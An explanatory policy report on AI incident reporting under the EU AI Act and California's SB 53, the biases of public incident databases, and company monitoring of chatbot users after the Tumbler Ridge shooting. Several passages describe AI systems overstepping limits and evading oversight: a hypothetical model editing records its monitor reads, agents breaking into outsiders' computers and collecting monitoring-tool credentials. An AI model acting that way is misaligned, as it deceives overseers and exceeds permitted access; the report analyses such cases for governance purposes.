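The European definition of a serious incident requires harm to have happened, but the harm can be small in scale. A single death qualifies, and so does unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool, which California's law doesn't cover. California generally requires a report only after either a catastrophe or an injury caused by a breach of the model's weights or a loss of control. However, a developer may have to report deception by a model before it has hurt anyone.

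Suppose a San Francisco developer uses its own frontier model to build a service that ranks emergency calls, and starts selling it to a French city in January 2028. The high-risk rules for such uses will apply by then.

| Date in 2028 | What the developer learns | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The model has been editing the records that its monitor reads | No incident report, because nobody has come to harm | Report by March 16, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
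| March 22 | A caller died after the model ranked a heart attack as routine | Report as soon as the developer suspects a link, and by April 1 at the latest | No report, unless the death resulted from a loss of control, in which case by April 6 |

California might learn about the March 1 problem three weeks before anyone dies, and New York would learn even sooner, by March 4, if its law applied. In France, the incident rules would not yet require a report, but the separate duty to correct dangerous systems (Article 20) may require the developer to warn the authorities if the missing records put callers at risk. If the city found out, European law might also require it to stop using the service before any incident report was due.

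The developer made both the model and the service, so it would report the March 22 death to the AI Office rather than to a French authority. California would require a report if the death happened because the model was evading its operators, but not if the model made an ordinary mistake in ranking the call.

If the caller had died in December 2026, the 10-day deadline would have had little practical effect because the high-risk rules didn't yet apply. But if the model was capable enough to count as a systemic risk, the developer would still have had to report the death to the AI Office without undue delay.

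### Is it too much paperwork?

The EU has partly conceded this objection by postponing the high-risk rules. It also dropped its plan to require a standard template for monitoring plans, so that companies could design their own. This may not help small companies, which might find it easier to fill in a standard form than to design a monitoring system, but they will be able to use a voluntary template.

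DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has broadly criticised the definition of a serious incident because the Act defines many of its terms loosely or not at all. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* questions whether authorities will apply the threshold uniformly. The Commission's draft guidance, summarised in Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, counts misclassifications, sharp drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as possible incidents or malfunctions. Nearly every system has some of these, but a provider has to report one only if it leads to one of the listed harms. This is hardest to judge when the harm is indirect or its seriousness is debatable.

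A company that is unsure whether it must report an incident can report it anyway. The Commission has said that reporting an incident with a general-purpose model is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a first report under Article 73 can be incomplete. The laws also avoid some duplication. Banks can meet their monitoring duty through existing financial rules, and California can accept reports made under a federal standard instead of its own. SB 53 imposes a light burden because it covers few companies and rare events. The complaint about burden is stronger against the EU's high-risk rules, which will cover many small providers whose products may never hurt anyone.

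### Are the thresholds too high?

Sidhu and colleagues describe a dispute about how much companies should have to report. Some researchers want mandatory reports of every incident and near miss, partly because harms that look trivial one at a time can be severe in total. But more reports mean more work for companies and the officials who read them. Officials who receive thousands of reports about minor errors, such as wrong opening hours, may overlook a serious one about a power station.

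A few high reporting thresholds are still hard to defend on those grounds. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments to SB 53 narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that result in harm. Under the narrower definition, if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until someone had been hurt. By then the thieves could have made any number of copies. Such thefts should be rare, so requiring companies to report each one would add almost no paperwork.

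Near misses are more difficult because they are common and people disagree about what counts as one. A rule limited to a few types, such as an AI agent breaking into an outsider's computers, would be easier to apply than a general duty to report near misses. Several such break-ins came to light in the summer of 2026, and none is reported to have hurt anyone.

### Who decides what is serious?

Both laws rely on the company to recognise a reportable event. California's fourth kind of incident depends on whether a model's deception shows a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and the developer makes the first judgement. The models that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's test also obtained credentials for a security monitoring tool. This might have been a step towards evading the monitor, or the models might have collected the credentials incidentally, along with others. A developer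 that did not want to report such a case could plausibly argue that it was incidental.

Martino Lena makes a broader version of this objection about the EU. In practice, developers show that they comply with the rules for general-purpose models by following a voluntary code of practice, which lets them largely choose what to disclose and how to justify it. One of her examples comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming that the model could have done the task. This is cautious because it risks overstating the danger rather than missing it, but OpenAI does not distinguish this judgment about which error to prefer from a technical detail in its report.

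The AI Office can demand documents and run its own tests, so it doesn't have to accept a developer's account. This is the biggest difference from California, where the state mostly receives what companies send. But officials can only question decisions they know about. Martino Lena proposes that the Office publish a list of the points in a model's life where developers have to make judgements, and require each developer to explain what it decided at each point and why. The Office could then compare companies and ask the outliers for reasons.

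The AI Office could not tell from the list which decisions were right. To judge that, it needs staff who can argue with a developer's engineers on equal terms. Under the Omnibus, the Office is to receive "adequate resources", but the amount depends on the EU's annual budget.

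## What can records of AI incidents show?

The incident reports that companies file under European and Californian law go to officials, who don't have to publish them. Anyone else who wants to know how often AI systems cause harm has to rely on public collections of incidents, drawn mostly from news reports. These collections are good evidence that a kind of harm can happen, and sometimes of how it happened, but poor evidence of whether it is becoming more common, because a rise in reports can also mean that more people are using AI or that journalists are paying more attention.

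### How a case gets into a database

The AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened to the public in 2020, depends on volunteers to submit reports, mostly news articles. Human editors decide which ones describe an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment "where an AI system is implicated". The editors record what published sources allege and don't rule on whether each allegation is true. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,460 incidents in the database, which had received 5,866 submissions. Of those submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, so what a small group reads has a large effect on what the database contains.

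The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, runs an almost entirely automatic monitor, described in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (in which AI led to harm), hazards (in which it plausibly could), and everything else. The OECD doesn't check whether the articles are accurate.

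In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,660 entries, but not every entry is a separate harmful event. Some of the hazards are only warnings, such as a speech by the head of the British intelligence service MI6. Two entries dated December 4 describe the same fall in the price of Bitcoin. The software collects articles about an event for only four days, and later coverage is likely to become a separate entry. A lawsuit in the news for two years could therefore appear many times.

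The third well-known collection, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, uses a language model to label the AIID's incidents by risk, cause and severity. Because it adds no cases of its own, a trend that appears in both collections is still only one piece of evidence. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* says that staff have spot-checked the labels but haven't completed a systematic validation.

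*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merges the AIID, the OECD monitor and a third database, AIAAIC. It removes OECD entries that involved no actual harm and combines duplicates, which leaves 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. That is probably the best available count of publicly recorded incidents, though it inherits the gaps in all three sources.

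### Why news coverage skews the record

According to Mengesha and colleagues, an incident must pass through six stages to reach a database. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and pass it to someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit its definition of an incident. An incident with an 80% chance of passing each stage would have about a 26% chance of reaching the database. If the chance at each stage were 50%, the overall chance would be under 2%.

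The chance that an incident is recorded varies widely between kinds of harm. A chatbot's shocking answer to an American user can spread across social media within hours. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never make the news, because no single applicant can see the pattern. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce an event that anyone can report. Every case in that study was described by a journalist, litigant, regulator or company, rather than by the child involved.

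The databases could still show trends if these biases stayed constant, but the biases change with the news. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing proportion of incidents in the AI Incident Database each year from 2021 to 2025, while the proportion caused by systems that weren't capable or robust enough fell. Systems may have become more reliable, or editors may have received more stories about deepfake scams. The AI Incident Database (2026) acknowledges that how prominent these scams are in the news affects what it takes in.

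Trends in reported incidents don't measure danger, because they also depend on what gets reported. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. The OECD's figures show that incidents and hazards have recently fallen as a share of all AI news. That share would fall if newspapers published more stories about AI companies' finances, even if the number of people harmed stayed the same. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public attention raises the number of reports while familiarity lowers it, and suggests that underreporting is probably the larger effect.

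Companies' public filings do little to fill the gaps. Allmendinger and colleagues compared incidents with the risks that 328 companies had disclosed to US investors. Of the 1,901 incidents with filings from before and after, half involved a type of risk that the company had disclosed neither beforehand nor in its next filing. The filings covered the risk type in 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. These disclosures are roughly in line with the law, which requires US companies to disclose what matters to investors. A harm to someone else counts only if it could cost the company money.

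### Do incidents leave any trace of the legal duties?

Researchers can also search the databases for signs that companies were monitoring their systems when something went wrong. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, did this for three sets of rules: the EU AI Act, NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. They started with 1,365 AIID records, kept relevant incidents from 2020 to 2026, and removed deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes, which left 480 incidents.

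A program searched the articles and the database's fields for evidence of each duty. Words such as "recall" or "shutdown", for example, suggested that a company had withdrawn its system. The program rated each incident as compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or lacking enough evidence.

| Duty | What the records showed |
|---|---|
| Monitoring after sale (EU AI Act, Article 72) | No evidence in 77.1% of incidents |
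| Reporting serious incidents (EU AI Act, Article 73) | No evidence in 82.9% of the incidents it was applied to |
| Continuous monitoring (NIST) | Evidence in 9.4% |
| Withdrawing or suspending a system (NIST) | Evidence in 57.5% |
| Assessing privacy risks in advance (GDPR) | Evidence in 0.4% |
| All GDPR duties together | Too little evidence to judge 92.2% of 219 incidents |

These figures reflect what journalists write about as well as what companies do. Reporters usually mention that a company pulled its product but rarely that it had a monitoring plan. Mumtaz and colleagues say their ratings do not replace a legal judgement, and they have not yet tested the keyword method against expert decisions.

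The 77.1% doesn't mean that most of these companies broke the law. Articles 72 and 73 didn't formally apply until August 2026, after the study appeared in May. They also cover only high-risk systems, yet the study rated all 480 incidents against Article 72. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies 35% of AIID incidents as high-risk. The share is probably higher among the 480, because most scams had already been removed, but it is unlikely to be close to 100%.

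Mumtaz and colleagues rely most on comparing incidents that companies found themselves with those that outsiders found. Under Article 72, 87.5% of the 24 internally detected incidents counted as at least partially compliant, compared with 5.3% of the other 456. They caution that companies with internal monitoring may be better run in other ways too. A more basic problem is that the method itself produced part of the gap. The program used how an incident came to light as part of its evidence of monitoring, so a company that found its own incident was already likely to score well.

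The finding that outsiders detected 95% of the incidents also calls for caution, because a public database mostly misses problems that a company finds and fixes quietly. In Microsoft's internal records, automated monitors raised most of the incidents. The study does show that the public usually can't tell from press reports whether a company was monitoring its system. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that mandatory reports could give outside investigators much fuller data.

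### Separating reports, use and harm

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to learn more from imperfect incident records. They point out that a raw count combines three things: how likely people are to report an incident, how much they use the system (its exposure), and how likely each use is to cause harm. Only a rise in the last shows that the system itself is becoming more dangerous.

An analyst starts with a precise question, such as how many crashes self-driving cars have per million miles each year, and then estimates total harm and total exposure in two periods. Official data are the best source, followed by a combination of partial sources and then expert judgement. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should not give an estimate.

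Dividing the growth in harm by the growth in exposure gives the change in harm per use. If harm doubles while use quadruples, harm per use has halved. The two trends together produce one of five labels:

| Label | Exposure | Harm per use | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Investigate urgently and consider new rules |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Keep monitoring in case the safeguards fail |
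| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protect the people who are still exposed |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Continue the current approach |
| Unclassifiable | Unclear or flat in at least one column | Unclear or flat in at least one column | Collect better data |

The analyst gives each estimate a margin of error. A program then draws thousands of random values within those margins and uses them to calculate a probability for each label.

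Self-driving cars are the clearest of the worked cases, because US regulators require companies to report certain crashes. The official data contain 537 relevant crash reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, mostly about property damage. The number of reports nearly doubled, but the cars also drove much further, about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The label is "mitigating", with a probability of 91%.

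The weak point is the 2025 mileage, which no source gives directly. Mengesha and colleagues estimated it by scaling up figures from Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. The conclusion holds with either estimate, since the 2025 rate would be about 7.5 with the higher share and about 4.4 with the lower. The comparison also assumes that companies reported the same proportion of crashes in both years, which is more plausible when the law requires reports.

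A case can be labelled "mitigating" even when the number of harmful incidents is rising. In another case, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. This case was also labelled "mitigating" because conversations in which users sought support related to self-harm had grown faster, tripling over the same period. The estimate depends heavily on applying OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot, and the probability of the label was only 59%.

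The other three cases, on cyberattacks, wrongful arrests after face recognition and deepfake investment scams, could not be classified. Criminals don't report how many people they try to cheat, so there is no exposure figure to divide by. The method therefore works least well for deliberate misuse, which many of the worst fears about AI involve.

### When reports rise but harm falls

Changes in how people report problems can make incident counts as misleading as changes in use can. Suppose reports about a hiring tool rise from 100 to 150 in a year, while employers use it three times as much and a new complaints form makes people more likely to report a problem.

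| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 150 |
| Share of incidents reported | 20% | 40% |
| Estimated incidents | 500 | 375 |
| Use, compared with year 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Incidents per unit of use | 500 | 125 |

The number of reports rose by 50%. Dividing it by the share of incidents that are reported gives the estimated number of incidents, which fell by a quarter. Dividing that estimate by the amount of use gives the incident rate, which fell by three quarters. An employer who looked only at the number of reports might drop a tool that was improving quickly.

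The result depends on the share of incidents reported, which is usually the hardest number to find. If that share had stayed at 20%, the 150 reports in the second year would represent 750 incidents, and the rate would have fallen by half. If it had dropped below 10%, they would represent more than 1,500 incidents, and the rate would have risen. Mengesha and colleagues compare trends partly because a constant bias cancels out, but a bias that doubles or halves between the two years does not.

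Surveys can help by asking a sample of people whether something happened to them and whether they told anyone. Surveys suggest that only about 4.8% of victims of ordinary consumer fraud in the United States complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. A survey about hiring tools would be harder, because many rejected applicants don't know that software was involved.

### What aviation and medicine can teach

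Aviation and medicine have collected safety reports for decades. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) uses their reporting systems as models for AI. Databases of AI incidents drawn from the news lack some of the features that make those systems useful.

Incident records can include near misses, which *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts as incidents along with events that caused harm. Near misses are valuable partly because they are more common than accidents. Suppose a system causes two accidents and 200 near misses a year, and a repair halves the danger. A fall from two accidents to one could easily be chance, but a fall from 200 near misses to 100 almost certainly isn't, provided people report them as often as before. Near misses also show what stopped the accident, which helps engineers decide which safeguards to keep.

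Confidentiality encourages people to report incidents they would otherwise keep quiet about. NASA collects aviation safety reports for the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying. Because NASA doesn't discipline pilots, a pilot who misheard an instruction can admit it, and other crews can learn from the mistake. Under a similar scheme for AI, an engineer might report that an agent tried to get round its permissions. However, outsiders can't check confidential reports. The California Report suggests that agencies could share anonymised findings with the rest of the industry.

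Voluntary reports don't show how often incidents happen. If near-miss reports double after a new scheme opens, that may be because pilots trust it more. Reports may also leave the cause unclear. In medicine, a report to the US vaccine safety system shows that someone fell ill after a vaccination, which may be a coincidence, so doctors treat such reports as a signal to investigate. The California Report likewise says that incident reporting for AI should complement randomised trials and large studies rather than replace them.

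A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee reports either. The California Report cites evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions. For AI incidents, it recommends starting with a narrow set of harms and adjusting the set as reports come in. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users.

The comparison with aviation is weakest on incentives. The California Report says that reporting works best when the people who report share an interest in reducing the risk. Pilots who report near collisions have that interest because they were on the plane, but an AI company often doesn't suffer the harm its product causes. The investor filings suggest that companies say least about harms to others.

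AI incidents can also be harder to recognise and investigate than aviation incidents. A hospital may not notice that its software missed a diagnosis, whereas a pilot knows when another aircraft came too close. Aircraft designs stay in service for decades, but a developer may replace a model before anyone has finished studying the first reports about it. Airlines log every flight, so safety researchers have the exposure figure that AI databases lack.

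Developers' own tests come closest to aviation records, because the tester can count every run and examine the near misses. Even so, rates from different tests are hard to compare. The share of runs with unauthorised activity was about 1,900 times higher in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise than in Anthropic's first search of its records. But the institute had deliberately loosened its controls, so the AI systems had very different opportunities to cause harm in the two sets of runs.

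## How far should companies watch their users, and when must they act?

Incident databases mostly record harm that has already happened. A company that monitors its own users may see signs of it earlier, and must then decide whether to tell the police. OpenAI faced that decision in June 2025 over a ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. It banned the account but did not tell the police. The user killed eight people the following February.

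### The Tumbler Ridge case

Automated systems that scan ChatGPT for misuse flagged the Tumbler Ridge suspect's account for possibly furthering violent activities, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). About a dozen employees debated whether to notify the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police*. OpenAI's threshold for a referral is an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no credible or imminent planning. The suspect later opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT.

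On February 10, 2026, the 18-year-old killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted police to the banned account.

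Families filed the first seven lawsuits in a US federal court in April, alleging negligence and a dangerously defective product (Michigan Public, 2026). *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reports that staff and students from the school filed another 30 in September. The province of British Columbia sued later that month. OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia's courts. On December 7 it also asked the US court to dismiss them, arguing that it had no legal duty to alert the police.

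| Point | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| OpenAI banned the account in June 2025, considered telling the police and decided against it | OpenAI admits this |
| The user opened a second account | OpenAI admits this |
| Company leaders rejected a staff recommendation to tell the police | British Columbia alleges this; OpenAI says reviewers found no "credible and imminent planning" |
| ChatGPT was defective, and OpenAI aided the attack | Plaintiffs allege this; OpenAI is contesting the suits |
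| OpenAI had a legal duty to tell the police | No court has ruled on this |
| A referral in June 2025 would have prevented the attack | Nobody has shown this |

The allegation about company leaders comes from the province's complaint, as described in Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. If executives did overrule reviewers who wanted to call the police, the fault lies in who made the decision. But the threshold itself may be at fault if reviewers applied it and the account fell short.

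In its defence, OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had refused the user's prompts more than 1,800 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). This is some evidence that the model's safeguards often worked, but so many refusals to one person are also a warning sign. A monitor that counted refusals by account could have raised another alarm, though it might have missed the pattern if they were spread over both accounts.

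OpenAI detected the problem and suspended the account, so the dispute is mainly about the threshold for telling the police. The attack came about eight months after the ban, and reviewers will usually not judge a threat to be imminent that far ahead, however carefully they apply the test. The ban also stopped OpenAI from monitoring an account it was worried about, and the user came back under another one.

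### More referrals and earlier responses

OpenAI has since told the Canadian government that it would refer the same account to the police if it found it today, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*. Yet in an April blog post, quoted in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the company still promised to notify police of "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI therefore seems to read those words more broadly than it did in 2025, and users can't tell from the wording what it would now report.

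In a post on October 30, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or just over two a day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the post gives no outcomes, no breakdown by place and no figure for an earlier quarter. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, also points out the missing baseline. The number could reflect a lower threshold for referral, better detection or an increase in threatening conversations, and readers can't tell from it how many of the people referred were dangerous.

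The same post announced responses less severe than calling the police. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such conversations. ChatGPT will also give all users less detail about past mass attacks and give teenagers less practical information about weapons. OpenAI already tells parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence, and it is working on a similar notice for when it pauses one.

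These intermediate steps improve on a choice between a ban and a police referral, because a company can take them on weaker evidence. But users can easily evade them, since someone whose chat ends can start again elsewhere, perhaps with a company that monitors less.

OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. To be useful, it should include the number of accounts that reviewers considered for referral, the number they referred, and what the police found. Outsiders could then begin to judge whether 200 referrals was too many or too few.

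### Could a company be safer if it doesn't look?

The plaintiffs can accuse OpenAI of ignoring a warning only because OpenAI's own monitoring produced one. A competitor that never scanned its traffic would have had no flag and no internal debate for a court to examine.

US law generally doesn't require people to protect strangers from someone else's violence. One exception is negligent undertaking, which applies when a person takes on the job of protecting others and does it carelessly. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a separate suit against OpenAI, includes this claim. Besides carelessness, the plaintiff normally has to show that the carelessness increased the danger, that someone relied on the protection, or that the defendant had taken over a duty owed to the victim. Looking for threats therefore creates some legal risk, but it doesn't make a company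 liable for everything it sees.

In the 1990s, American court rulings similarly discouraged online forums from moderating what users posted. In 1991, a federal court found that CompuServe wasn't liable for defamatory material it had not reviewed. Four years later, a New York court treated Prodigy as a publisher, largely because it moderated its message boards. Congress removed this deterrent in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Lawyers disagree about whether that section covers text that a chatbot writes itself.

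The opposite danger is that a company reports almost everyone. As an invented example, suppose it expects to pay $10 million if it fails to report a user who later kills someone, while each report costs it $1,000 in staff time. It saves money by reporting anyone whose chance of killing is above 1 in 10,000. Nearly all the people close to that threshold would never kill anyone, yet they would bear most of the harm from being reported by mistake. Penalizing only the failure to report therefore leads to over-reporting. If the company also had to pay $100,000 for each mistaken report, the threshold would rise to 1 in 100.

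Choosing not to monitor users protects a company from only some legal claims. The families' claim that ChatGPT was defective concerns its design, so it could succeed even against a company that monitored nothing.

US law on child sexual abuse images suggests one solution. Companies must report such images when they find them but don't have to search for them. Many search anyway, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports from the first half of 2026. Threats are harder to identify, because an image of abuse is itself illegal and often matches a known file, while a violent message may be a threat, a joke or a scene from a novel. A duty to report threats would need to protect companies that follow a published procedure in good faith, or their lawyers would have reason to recommend less monitoring. That protection should depend on evidence that staff follow the procedure,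 not just on how well it is written.

### What monitoring costs users

People ask chatbots about illnesses, failing marriages and crimes they have suffered or committed. Even if nobody misuses these conversations, it can be humiliating to learn that a stranger has read them. Because dangerous users are rare, most conversations that reviewers read will come from harmless people.

A mistaken report to the police does more damage. In 2022, Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times that Google had flagged photographs a San Francisco father took of his young son for a doctor. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account. A mistaken report about violent language could be worse, because officers may arrive expecting an armed attacker and find someone in a mental health crisis.

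Monitoring can also stop people from asking questions. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) studied traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. Views dropped after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how widely the US government was monitoring the internet. Some of the people who stopped reading were presumably students or people following the news. With chatbots, the most worrying case is someone who has violent thoughts, doesn't want to act on them, and decides asking for help is too risky.

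Finally, people the user never had in mind can gain access to stored conversations. OpenAI (2026) says it gives user data to governments only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, government requests for the content of conversations rose from 75 to 146, and requests for other account data rose from 224 to 620. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter, so it was volunteering information about users more often than governments had recently been requesting their conversations.

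OpenAI turns down some requests from officials for data. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests but only one of ten emergency requests.

Private litigants can obtain conversations too. News organisations suing OpenAI over copyright persuaded a court to make the company keep ChatGPT output that users wanted to delete. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented" privacy violation, according to Law360's *OpenAI* (2025). A later order required the company to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A judge upheld that order on January 5, 2026, partly because users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Removing names helps, but a user who mentions a rare disease, a job and a small town may still be easy to recognise.

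In a letter quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI warned in that case that anyone who sues an AI company could demand tens of millions of conversations. The concern is reasonable, though OpenAI also had a commercial interest in withholding the logs. It raised privacy again when it tried to keep the Tumbler Ridge conversations sealed, but on December 3 the judge refused a blanket seal and allowed only narrow redactions. She noted that no person or public body in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts disclosure of electronic messages, applies to ChatGPT, so users' chats may not have the same legal protection as email.

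### Seeing patterns without seeing people

Some monitoring doesn't require anyone to read individual conversations. Anthropic described a system for this in *Clio* (2024). It works in five steps, most of which *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a later study of its privacy, also sets out:

1. **Extract.** A language model reads each conversation and writes a short description of some feature of it, such as what the user wanted. It has instructions to leave out identifying details. A nurse's long complaint about her manager might become "help with writing a workplace complaint".
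2. **Group.** A program turns the descriptions into lists of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings end up close together, and sorts them into clusters.
3. **Filter and summarise.** The system discards clusters that contain too few conversations or users. *CLIOPATRA* gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example. A model writes a summary of each remaining cluster.
4. **Audit.** Another model grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, where 1 means that it contains names or other direct identifiers. The system can then remove summaries that reveal too much.
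5. **Arrange.** The system sorts the clusters into a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with "workplace problems" and move down to "complaints about managers".

The analyst sees what many people are doing without seeing who they are. This helps find misuse that nobody thought to build a filter for. *Clio* describes a network of accounts that generated spam for search engines. Each conversation looked harmless on its own, so the misuse was visible only in the pattern across accounts. The method can also expose a filter's mistakes, for instance if a large cluster of flagged conversations turns out to be about fantasy games.

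Clio can't find a lone dangerous user. If 100 of a service's 100 million daily conversations are dangerous, as in the earlier filter example, a sample of one million would contain one of them on average, and the minimum cluster size would remove it. Even if Clio processed all 100 million, the dangerous conversations might be split across ten subjects, in clusters of only ten each. Clio could have shown OpenAI that many people were asking about past mass attacks, but it would not have identified one user in Tumbler Ridge.

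Aggregation also does not delete the original conversations. A court can still order the company to hand over any that it keeps, even if the company hides them from its own analysts.

*Clio* acknowledges two remaining privacy risks. Safeguards that rely on similar models might all miss the same identifying detail, and a summary might reveal something sensitive about a small community without naming anyone in it. *CLIOPATRA* investigates how an attacker might extract private information despite the safeguards. For example, a minimum cluster size gives little protection if the attacker wrote 49 of the 50 conversations in a cluster.

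Developers have since extended the idea in two ways. One gives reviewers more detail about what particular agents are doing. Anthropic's *Monitoring Computer Use via Hierarchical Summarization* (2025) describes a system that summarises each session of an AI agent operating a computer, then summarises those summaries. This helps reviewers notice activity that looks harmful only in aggregate, such as fake clicks on advertisements.

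By contrast, *Urania* (2025), a paper by Google researchers, adds a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. Under the basic version, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy.

This guarantee quantifies the trade-off between privacy and detail. At ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7, so if an alarm sounds 0.1% of the time when a certain dangerous user is absent from the data, it can sound at most 0.27% of the time when that user is present. An alarm that caught such a user 95% of the time, with the same false alarm rate, would need a factor of at least 950, which is too weak a guarantee to give anyone much protection. No system can both strongly hide every individual and reliably pick out the dangerous one. A company needs separate tools for the two jobs, with tighter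 control over who can use the one that identifies people.

### When should a company have to tell someone?

OpenAI told the court that it doesn't have the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. That duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 a patient told a therapist at the university that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist told the campus police, who detained the patient but soon released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the patient killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim. California later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims.

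A duty like this makes good sense for AI companies when there is someone to warn. If the clinics' software supplier discovers that a man has been using the appointment agent to find his former partner and warns her, she can change her appointment or ask for protection, even if the police do nothing. The duty fits an attack on a school less well, because there may be no named target. A therapist has also met the patient and is trained to judge danger, while an AI company may have only a few pages of text from a person whose real name it doesn't know.

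The duty might even make people less safe. Griffin Edwards's *Doing Their Duty* (2014) compared US states that adopted such laws at different times and estimated that mandatory duties to warn increased homicides by 5%. This may be because patients hide violent thoughts or therapists avoid treating violent people. One study of therapists can't establish that the same would happen with chatbots, but it is a good reason to be cautious about a broad duty with heavy penalties.

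An imminent-threat standard protects privacy better. It produces fewer reports, and the police can act on most of them at once. But a conversation often doesn't show when someone plans to act, and the Tumbler Ridge case suggests that waiting until the timing is clear can be disastrous.

The Supreme Court of Canada interpreted imminence more flexibly in *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a case in which a British Columbia psychiatrist wanted to reveal what an accused man had told him. The court asked whether there was a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, whether the harm would be death or serious injury, and whether the danger was imminent. But it said a threat can be urgent even when the danger lies some way in the future. The ruling permits disclosure but doesn't require it. AI companies could still borrow the approach by giving the most weight to how credible and serious a threat is.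 If the timing is unclear, they could have a second reviewer examine the account promptly and check it again a month later, instead of closing the case.

An independent body could take some of these decisions away from the company. The closest existing model is the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. OpenAI explains that the center reviews its reports of child abuse material and sends them to the police. A similar body for violent threats would have no product to protect. It could apply one standard to all companies and might notice that two of them had banned the same person. If the allegation about OpenAI's leaders is true, such a body would have been valuable in June 2025, because the reviewers could have taken their concerns to someone outside the company.

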